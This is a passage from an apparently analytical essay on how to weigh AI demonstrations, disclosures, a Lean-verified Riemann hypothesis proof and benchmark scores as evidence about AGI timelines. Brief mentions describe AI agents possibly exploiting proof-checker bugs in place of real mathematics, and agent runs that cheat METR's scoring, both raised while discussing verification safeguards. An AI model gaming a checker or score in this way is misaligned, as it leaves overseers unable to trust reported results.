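| Reliability has probability 0.7 without AGI by 2030, not 0.5 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 22.2% |
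| Reliability has probability 0.1 without AGI by 2030, not 0.5 | 50.7% | 21.5% | 66.7% |
| Prior of 5%, not 20% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Prior of 50%, not 20% | 59.7% | 51.0% | 61.5% |

The prior affects the final forecast most, but it does not affect the likelihood ratio. The ratio for the announced success depends most on the probability of a reliable agent if AGI is not near. Lowering that probability from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the forecast after a success from 27% to 51%.

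The same change adds less than a percentage point to the forecast after the selected video. The video is only weak evidence that the agent is reliable, so what reliability would imply about AGI has little effect. The number of attempts and how often an unreliable agent succeeds matter more here. The two steps also depend on each other. If reliability has probability 0.1 without AGI by 2030 and unreliable agents succeed only 1% of the time, the forecast after the video is 44%, far higher than with either change alone.

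A forecaster can estimate the ratio in the second step by imagining that AGI is still thirty years away and asking whether she would be surprised to see this ability today. The history of chess suggests that superhuman play wouldn't surprise her, so the ratio for chess is close to 1. One system that reliably did twenty unrelated office jobs would surprise her much more. Sceptics who warn that performance is not competence are in effect arguing that this ratio is small. Evidence about a wider range of tasks could answer them, but careful testing of the demonstrated task can't.

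### When no demonstration appears

The previous section showed that if publicity raises a forecast, its absence must lower it. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the general rule. If H is the hypothesis and E the evidence,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is today's forecast, and the right side is the weighted average of the two possible later forecasts. If that average were higher, the forecaster should already have raised today's forecast.

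The announced attempt had a 54.8% chance of success overall. Success takes the forecast to 27%, and failure would have taken it to 11.5%:

0.548 × 27.0% + 0.452 × 11.5% = 20%

The two outcomes are much less even for the private attempts. If everyone knows that the company will make 20 attempts and publish any success, there is a 95% chance of a video, which raises the forecast by 0.6 points, and a 5% chance of no video, which lowers it by 11 points, to 9.1%. Yudkowsky says more generally that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction goes with a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

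This rule limits a common sceptical reply, that the company could have produced such a video anyway. If that is right, the video deserves very little weight, but the sceptic must also agree that it would have been startling if the company had tried to produce one and failed. Someone who dismisses every successful demonstration as marketing, yet expects no successes if AGI is far away, is breaking the rule. Yudkowsky's example of this mistake comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described the reasoning of witch-hunters. They took either a wicked life or a good one as proof of guilt, since witches supposedly try to appear virtuous. Enthusiasts can make the same mistake by taking a launch as a sign that AGI is close and a quiet year as a sign that companies are hiding something enormous.

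### What silence reveals

The fall to 9.1% depended on everyone knowing that the company had tried. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models this kind of situation with a salesman who has data about a product's quality. He can withhold any of the data but can't falsify it, and he earns more when the buyer thinks better of the product. If the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, the only stable outcome is that he reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

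Suppose, for example, that each company has measured its agent's success rate, which is equally likely to be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and that buyers know this. If every company kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 50%. Companies with 70% or 90% would then gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent companies can only have 10%, 30% or 50%, so buyers assume 30%. Companies with 50% now gain by publishing, which lowers the assumption to 20%, and then companies with 30% publish as well. Only companies with 10% have nothing to gain, so buyers who hear nothing correctly infer 10%. Economists call this process unravelling.

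Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to see only a few of the salesman's results. In one stable outcome, the salesman always presents the best ones, and the buyer assumes that each hidden result is no better than the worst one shown. If each result is either a success or a failure and the salesman shows a success, the hidden results could still be either. The buyer therefore learns only that at least one of the salesman's results was a success, as in the best-of-20 calculation.

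Unravelling fails when the audience can't be sure that the company has a result to withhold. Milgrom suggested studying a salesman whose amount of data nobody could verify, but left the problem to others. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the earnings themselves. Dye's answer was that a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company in the example never measured its success rate. Companies with 10% or 30% now stay silent, and the audience can't tell them apart from those that have no figure. The agents of silent companies succeed 41% of the time on average, which is below the overall average of 50% but well above 10%. If there is only a 10% chance that the company never measured, the average for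 silent companies is 24%.

The same doubt makes a missing video much less informative. If there is a 50% chance, regardless of when AGI arrives, that the company never tried to film its agent, a missing video lowers the forecast from 20% to 19.4% instead of to 9.1%.

Disclosure can also be expensive. A company may not want to show competitors what its unreleased model can do, or may fear a regulator's reaction. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combined this explanation with Dye's by giving each manager a private cost of disclosing, which outsiders can only guess. A manager who has no information behaves like one whose cost is infinite. If V is the value that the market assigns to a silent firm, x the firm's true value and c the cost, the manager stays silent whenever x is less than V + c, so

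V = the average of x among firms for which x < V + c

When c is always zero, the model gives Milgrom's result, and larger costs let better firms stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to managers' published earnings forecasts and found that costs were high on average and varied widely. The forecasts also included much bad news, which the older models can't explain. A forecaster who can't see these costs shouldn't be confident about what a particular silence means.

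Even a company that publishes its record may leave doubt about where the record begins. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) discusses new hedge funds, which trade privately for a while before they accept outside money. The manager then shows investors recent returns, but he can leave out a bad start because investors don't know when trading began. Some suspicion remains however long the published record is, because the true one could be longer. A developer who publishes an agent's last ten successes can likewise leave out earlier failures if nobody knows when the attempts began.

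Two other failures depend on the audience. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) deals with audiences that have only a few options, such as a policymaker choosing among a few policies. A slightly better result wouldn't change the policymaker's decision, so the company gains nothing by revealing it. Audiences may also be too trusting. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders showed good results and hid bad ones, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. If buyers in the example assumed 50% whenever a company was silent, companies with 10% and 30% would both stay silent. The silent companies would average 20%, which is worse than the buyers assume but better than the worst case.

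Several of these conditions hold for AI companies. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) warns that developers can choose what goes into voluntary benchmark disclosures and "model cards", the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies publish more about capabilities than about risks, and that only 4 of the 13 it assessed both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Because good capability scores help sell a product and published risks could bring lawsuits, a company may stay silent about risks for reasons that have little to do with its test results or with AGI.

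A missing capability result is most informative when everyone knows that the test is cheap to run, that competitors report their scores and that the company has almost certainly run it. If a company launches a new model without reporting its score on such a benchmark, it is reasonable to guess that the score was low. Outsiders can infer very little when a secret research project publishes nothing for a year.

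### Expecting to be persuaded later

Conservation of expected evidence also applies to demonstrations that nobody has made yet. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that whenever a better AI model came out, many people became much more worried about a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they already expected models to improve that much, they should have been worried beforehand.

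Carlsmith used GPT-6, which was then hypothetical, as an example. Suppose someone gives it an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But she might say 10% while GPT-6 is still an abstraction, because nothing around her feels dangerous yet. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together, these figures implied that he would be about 92% sure things would be fine once he saw such a system. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

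The same reasoning works for timelines. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2035. She thinks there is an 80% chance that within two years an AI agent will run a small firm's accounts for a month without help, and she knows that seeing this would raise her forecast to 20%. Those three numbers can't all be right. Even if her forecast would fall to zero without such an agent, the average of her future forecasts is at least 0.8 × 20% = 16%. She must either raise her forecast to at least 16% now, or decide that the agent is less likely or less convincing than she said.

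According to Carlsmith, nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will later become x times as large. Someone at 5%, for example, should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10% and at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 20%. The limit also applies to confident enthusiasts, so someone who is 95% sure of AGI by 2030 should see at most a 50% chance that their 5% doubt will ever double.

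People can still predict which way their forecasts are likely to move. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will pass a sign saying so after one mile. She is therefore 80% confident that she will see no sign and raise her estimate of the risk to 10%. This is consistent because seeing the sign would lower her estimate to zero. A sceptic can likewise expect each year's demonstrations to raise her forecast, provided the increases are small and she would lower it sharply if progress stalled.

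Sceptics can reasonably give a selected video almost no weight, but they can't reasonably wait for evidence that they already expect to see and know will persuade them. "I'll believe it when an AI does X" is reasonable only for someone who also says how likely X is and whose forecast today takes that probability into account.

A sceptic can answer that she expects the next demonstration to impress her, but also expects the impression to be wrong. Carlsmith allows for this. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will feel sure of a crash once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance because of that. On AI, though, he generally trusts his later judgement more, because he will have seen more by then. Brooks's argument about performance and competence suggests the opposite, that people watching a machine at close range are especially likely to overrate it.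 Which of them is right probably depends on what the later self will have seen. A month of the firm's accounts, errors included, is a better reason to trust the sceptic's later judgement than a polished video. If she does expect to be fooled, she should write down now how much the demonstration should change her estimate, and keep to that figure after watching it.

Carlsmith warns against taking consistency too far, however. He more than doubled his 5% soon after publishing it, although by his own rule he should have given that less than a 50% chance. He wasn't sure he had seen enough new evidence to justify the change, and concluded that the old number had probably been wrong. A forecaster in that position should adopt the better number, even if no single demonstration explains the difference.

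## How to check a demonstration

The calculations above need inputs that a video or press release rarely supplies, such as the number of attempts behind the demonstration. A forecaster can find most of these inputs by asking six questions.

1. Who chose the task, and when? If an outsider chose it after the developers had finished the system, a success is evidence about similar tasks too. If the developers chose it, or built the system around it, a success may be evidence about that task alone.
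2. How many attempts did the developers make? The more failures they may have hidden, the less a success reveals about reliability, as with the trip-planning video.
3. What did people do during the run? Anything they supplied, from a hint to a touch on the steering wheel, is work that the system did not do. The forecaster should judge the system on what remains.
4. Can outsiders repeat it? If they can, nobody has to rely on the company's honesty, and outsiders can count the failures themselves.
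5. Does the task resemble the training data? A system that has already met the answer, or a near copy of it, may only be recalling it. Success on a problem that nobody had solved rules this out.
6. What would failure have looked like? A success is informative if a failure would have been public. It is much less informative if a failure would have stayed private, or if the company could have presented almost any result as a success.

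Doubt about a company's honesty also limits how strong the evidence from a demonstration can be. The trip-planning agent's announced success had a likelihood ratio of 9. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company staged the event so that the agent would appear to succeed however good or bad it was. A reliable agent would then appear to succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91, and an unreliable one with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, so the ratio would fall to 4.8. If the task were so hard that an unreliable agent could never do it, the ratio would be infinite without staging, but only 0.91 ÷ 0.1, or about 9, with a 10% chance of staging. A more impressive feat wouldn't raise the ratio further unless viewers had better grounds for ruling out staging.

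### A translation machine built around its sentences

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed an English translation every six or seven seconds. The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page the next day. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result "an unqualified success". It also quoted Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist behind the project, who thought that electronic translation in important areas of several languages might well be a fact "five, perhaps three years hence".

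*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how the system worked. Its dictionary held 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules chose between the equivalents or changed the word order, using only the neighbouring item. For instance, the stem *ugl-* can belong to the Russian word for "angle" or "coal". The computer printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

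The linguists who wrote these rules also chose the sentences, which let them work around missing rules. When the program lacked the rule needed to choose the right word, the team put a translation that suited the test sentences into the dictionary, as Garvin (1967), one of the designers, admitted in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*.

Most of the sixty or so sentences, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal", were about chemistry and followed a few patterns. With more vocabulary, the program could have translated more sentences like these. Journalists preferred the twenty or so sentences on other subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". According to Hutchins, the team had designed dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences. None of the Russian sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause.

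Before the public run, the team had given the sentences and instructions to officials in Washington who knew no Russian, and the officials had worked out the right translations by hand. The run tested only whether the computer could follow the same instructions, so even a failure would have taught people almost nothing about translation. Garvin conceded that running the program showed nothing about translation beyond what the written rules already contained.

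A careful reader could have found much of this in the press release. IBM stated that the six rules covered every word in every sentence the machine received, and that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. Dostert called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight. He also guessed that general scientific literature might need as many as a hundred rules. When his group won proper funding in 1956, it studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

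In November 1966, nearly thirteen years after the demonstration had made good translation seem close, a committee known as ALPAC reviewed the field for American funders. Its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that none was likely to soon. Hutchins points out that the committee used the 1954 demonstration against later research. Translations from Georgetown's newer systems needed heavy editing, whereas those of 1954 had needed none. This comparison made real progress look like decline. It was unfair because the newer systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them.

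The reaction also went too far. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes how the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and left the public believing that machine translation was hopeless. People now translate Russian on their phones for free. The 1954 demonstration was almost worthless as evidence that machine translation would arrive within five years or that it would never arrive.

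### Tesla's drive and Google's conversation

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of one of its cars driving from a house to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto, California, and parking itself. According to an opening caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and was not doing anything. In sworn testimony in July 2022, for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, explained how the company had made the video. According to Reuters, which reported the testimony in January 2023, the car followed a route the team had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, something customers' cars could not do. Drivers took control during practice runs, and one car hit a fence while trying to park with nobody in it. Elluswamy said the video portrayed what Tesla could build into its system, not what customers could use in 2016.

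A public record gives some idea of the failures that viewers did not see. Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its self-driving test cars covered about 550 miles on the state's roads in 2016, and that drivers took over, or the system handed back control, 182 times, or about once every three miles. If these interruptions came at random, a car would complete a ten-mile drive without one about 4% of the time. A crew that tried 20 times would have a roughly even chance of filming at least one uninterrupted drive.

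Google's December 2023 video of Gemini, then its newest AI model, concealed how much people had helped the model. Gemini appears to watch someone draw, play games and move objects, and to chat aloud about what it sees. That conversation never took place. Google told Bloomberg that it had given the model still frames from the footage and written prompts, some of which appeared in its own blog post. In the video, Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors after a person silently makes three hand shapes. In fact, someone had shown the model all three shapes together, asked what the person was doing, and hinted that it was a game.

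Google maintained that the model's answers were real, though shortened. If so, the video was fair evidence that Gemini could interpret pictures, but not that it could follow events as they happened or decide when to speak, because people had chosen the frames and written the questions. The video's description mentioned that delays and answers had been shortened, but not that Gemini had been given still frames.

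However, an edited video doesn't show that the missing ability is far away. In December 2024, a year after its video, Google released a version of Gemini that developers could use for spoken conversations about live video. Tesla began giving some passengers in Austin, Texas, rides with no employee in the car in January 2026, more than nine years after its video.

### From one good drive to a taxi service

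Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer-vision team for Tesla's Autopilot from 2017 to 2022, explained the delay between demonstration and product in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first "nine" of reliability, and in his experience each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. He also remembered riding around Palo Alto in about 2014 in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. The car drove perfectly, and he concluded that the product was close.

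High reliability at each step matters because most work has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time, and at 99.9% per step, it will succeed 98% of the time. Someone who watched a single step would struggle to tell the three agents apart.

Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about six years after Karpathy's ride. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. By its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places.

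Driverless taxis are still not fully reliable. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and the company suspended the service. Remote staff also advise cars that can't work out what to do, so the question of how much people contribute applies to finished products as well as to videos. A passenger would have been wrong to expect driverless taxis everywhere within a few years of that perfect ride, but the delay did not mean that they would never work.

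Karpathy thinks serious software work resembles driving in this respect, since one mistake can expose the private data of millions of people. His rule doesn't give a date for AGI, because the same amount of work takes less time if more people do it or if AI systems do some of it. The number of nines of reliability needed also depends on the job. An assistant that drafts emails is useful with one, and a system that has to match skilled professionals needs only as many as they achieve.

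### A proof that anyone can check

In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly prime numbers occur. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by pretending that each whole number x has a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. This gives an estimate of the number of primes up to any number n. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most roughly the square root of n. For example, there are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about a million.

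On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found while working with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step. There was no ordinary paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert who thought Alpöge's short outline read as if an insane person had written it, and took the result seriously only because of the Lean code.

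Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, answered all four within about a day.

They first had to be sure that the code was about the right problem. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not pick a convenient one. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine the error in the estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. Under the hypothesis, every zero apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of exactly ½.

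Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Without such a comparison, an author could redefine a term unnoticed and prove something trivial.

The remaining question was whether the reasoning was valid. Lean reduces a proof to a huge number of elementary steps, and a small program called a kernel accepts only those that the rules of logic allow. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran several kernels on the proof and recorded the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. The theorem depended only on Lean's three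 standard axioms.

Kernels can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has never seen an agent do this unless told to, but he wrote con-leche partly to remove the worry. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Aaronson, who wrote before the checks had finished, expected the result to stand. He noted that mathematicians had so far retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, but none that had them.

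In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean has verified it is still basically an appeal to authority. He is right that most people will take someone's word for it, but they no longer have to take the word of Alpöge or his employer, who gain from being believed. They can rely on many people with no stake in the result, any of whom could have exposed a failure. A doubter with a powerful computer can download the proof and repeat the con-leche check in minutes. The risk of a trick, which limited the earlier ratio to about 9, has almost disappeared.

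Lean certifies only the formal theorem. According to Torres, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. A Lean proof can therefore be valid without supporting the written argument published with it. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written argument.

Some mathematicians and philosophers want more from a proof than certainty. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complains that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof, and that AI companies use such milestones as publicity. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians value proofs partly because they can share and understand the ideas in them. These are serious complaints about the proof's value to mathematics,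 but they matter less to a forecaster, who wants to know what an AI system helped to do.

### What Lean cannot certify

Forecasters still rely on Anthropic and Alpöge for other facts they need. Outsiders don't know how many attempts preceded this one, although at least one fell short. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis when asked, but had produced a different result as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the problem was no closer to a solution. As with any verified proof, unreported failures matter mainly for estimating how often the system could do something similar.

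The division of labour between Alpöge and Claude is also uncertain. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge takes credit for deciding to combine two ideas and for finding the right setting in which to do it, but writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The steps he lists run from 6 October, when OpenAI published a result that he built on, to 16 November. Outsiders can repeat the check of the finished proof but not the discovery, because Anthropic has not released the model that Alpöge used (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*).

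Claude had certainly trained on a great deal of number theory, and one specialist told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the field's work from the past 50 years. But nobody had published a proof for it to copy. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had privately circulated a 940-page draft written without AI, but he was attempting a different proof, and readers soon reported problems in it.

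### Two readings of the Riemann proof

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks many people have misread it. He argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who guided the work for months. Alpöge and Claude also relied on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics, which hundreds of people or more had spent years writing. Medicine and business have no comparable resource, and answers there are much harder to check. Marcus compares the result to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but proved useful for little else.

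Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws a far more alarming conclusion. He says the hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named over three decades as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He compares the announcement to a company revealing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium can't yet be used in a bomb, but the same process could soon produce uranium that can. He adds that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

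Marcus's point about human guidance shows that the system was not AGI in November 2026. It is weaker evidence about how long people will remain necessary. Quanta Magazine contrasts this proof with other recent AI results, which did not seem to need an expert guide, and Torres reports that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The need for guidance may rise with the difficulty of the problem, in which case better models will need less of it. Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is also loose, because Claude, unlike a chess computer, does many other kinds of work, though unevenly.

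Yudkowsky's point about naming the problem in advance answers the question of who chose the task. An AI system that solves one famous problem out of many may have solved the one that happened to suit it, but that objection is harder to make about a problem people had singled out years before. The warnings came from mathematicians as well as AI theorists. Häggström recalls that in 2024 Sutherland, who later helped verify the proof, said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

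Naming a test in advance prevents anyone from choosing it to fit the result, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue passed that test almost two decades later without being intelligent in any general way.

Mowshowitz concedes that the missed forecast of 2035, from the forecasting site Metaculus, was probably somewhat stale, because many users don't update their entries. Surveys also dated other mathematical breakthroughs too late. How far a forecast of AGI should move depends on how much more likely the breakthrough was if AGI is close than if it isn't, rather than on how surprising it was. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, and thinks a proof in 2026 had a 10% chance if AGI is that close and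 a 5% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 2, and her forecast rises to 33%. Someone whose views are closer to Marcus's might also start at 20% but put the chances of the proof at 6% and 5%. The proof would surprise him about as much, but his ratio is 1.2 and his forecast rises only to 23%.

Häggström mentions the suggestion that the problem was merely easier than people had thought. He cites Nate Soares, another prominent commentator on AI risk, who replies that finding radically more efficient AI methods may also be easier than people think. Soares may be right, but one surprise doesn't show that every hard problem is easy.

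Marcus and Yudkowsky both expect AI to do best where it can test its answers. The proof fits both accounts, so it can't by itself show which of them is right where they disagree.

### Evidence from work that no program can mark

Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, imagines a world in which AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Researchers could test whether we live in that world by comparing the model behind a leap in mathematics with its predecessor on such work. For example, they could have both models negotiate contracts and ask experienced negotiators to judge the results without knowing which model produced them. The newer model should be clearly better if mathematical skill reflects a general ability, but if Marcus is right, the gap between mathematics and everything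 else should widen.

The outsiders should choose the tasks after the developers have finished both models, and should count every failure. They should also follow some of the work long enough to see its consequences, because a contract that impresses a reader at first can prove disastrous a year later.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an ability is equally likely to be general or not. She gives the newer model a 70% chance of a clear improvement in a given field if the ability is general, and a 20% chance if it is not. An improvement would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5, and would raise her probability that the ability is general to 78%. No improvement would have a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38, and would lower it to 27%. Results from several very different fields would count for more than repeated results from one, since performance on two kinds of contract might improve for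 the same narrow reason.

Experimental science offers another test. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, writes as a neuroscientist, whose field depends on experiments and data and has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to certify findings. An AI system and specialists could each record their predictions before anyone runs an experiment. If the system consistently beat the specialists on questions that other scientists had chosen, it would show judgement that it could not have gained from checking proofs. Good explanations of known results would be much weaker evidence.

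AI research is a special case because researchers can test many ideas by training a model and measuring its performance. If AI succeeded at this research, that would support Yudkowsky's warning even if AI remained poor at negotiating contracts. Genewein and colleagues estimate recent gains from better algorithms at about threefold a year. A sustained increase well above that rate would be strong evidence for his warning if researchers could trace it to ideas from AI systems. If AI kept proving great theorems for several years while the rate stayed the same, his argument would look much weaker.

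The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI includes occupations in which people may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, so success in testable fields is not enough to meet that definition. Self-improving AI could still meet it quickly if the better systems it built also had better judgement in such work.

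## How to read benchmark scores and trials on real work

A benchmark avoids the worst faults of a demonstration because its tasks are fixed and its failures are counted. Developers can't show only the tasks that went well, and readers know how many attempts produced the successes, a number missing from the trip-planning video. Later models attempt the same tasks, so readers can compare scores from different months.

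When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar environments, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. A video of a model solving one environment might have looked the same in both months.

### How a score can mislead

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a test's answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and can work out half of the rest. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, but would get only 50% on a fresh test. Keeping the tasks secret prevents most of this inflation. To keep its tasks secret when it tests an open model, METR needs a hosting company that stores none of the data, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

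Developers can also train a model on tasks like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' results on METR's tests depended heavily on the 14 tasks that take people one to four hours, where one extra success raises the success rate by seven percentage points. The topics were public, and many of the tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies were already training their models to do for commercial reasons. A model trained this way does get better at cybersecurity, but its score becomes a poorer guide to how well it would do other work.

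Scores also depend on the test set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Anthropic's model was therefore ahead in the standard set-up, but someone who compared its 79% with Astra's 100% would conclude that OpenAI's was better.

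The standard score is fairer for comparing companies. The adapted score may be more useful for forecasting a timeline, because anyone who built AGI would give it whatever set-up suited it best, but only if the adaptation would also help with other work. With either set-up, the score has risen by about 70 points or more since March, so the choice of set-up can't explain most of the progress.

Finally, benchmarks tend to use clean tasks, with complete instructions and an answer that a program can mark. This is the main problem with METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress.

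### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR calculates the time horizon in five steps.

1. Its staff assemble more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. They pay skilled people to do most of the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. (They use the geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very slow attempts.) Where they have no reliable timings, they use estimates.
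3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring.
4. The staff fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
5. They plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fit a trend.

If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve in the fourth step is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

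A task of length h gives a chance of exactly one half, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that models' 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the curve then gives these figures:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
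|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 90% | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes |

The last row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. But the table shows why a model can have a horizon of a working week and still be unfit to work unsupervised for an hour where mistakes have serious consequences.

The hours in a 40-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and agents usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week, because the human times come from people new to the project, such as freelance contractors, and someone who already knew the code would often need less time. Success also varies among test tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours,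 it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

By early 2026, few test tasks were still hard for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) of METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

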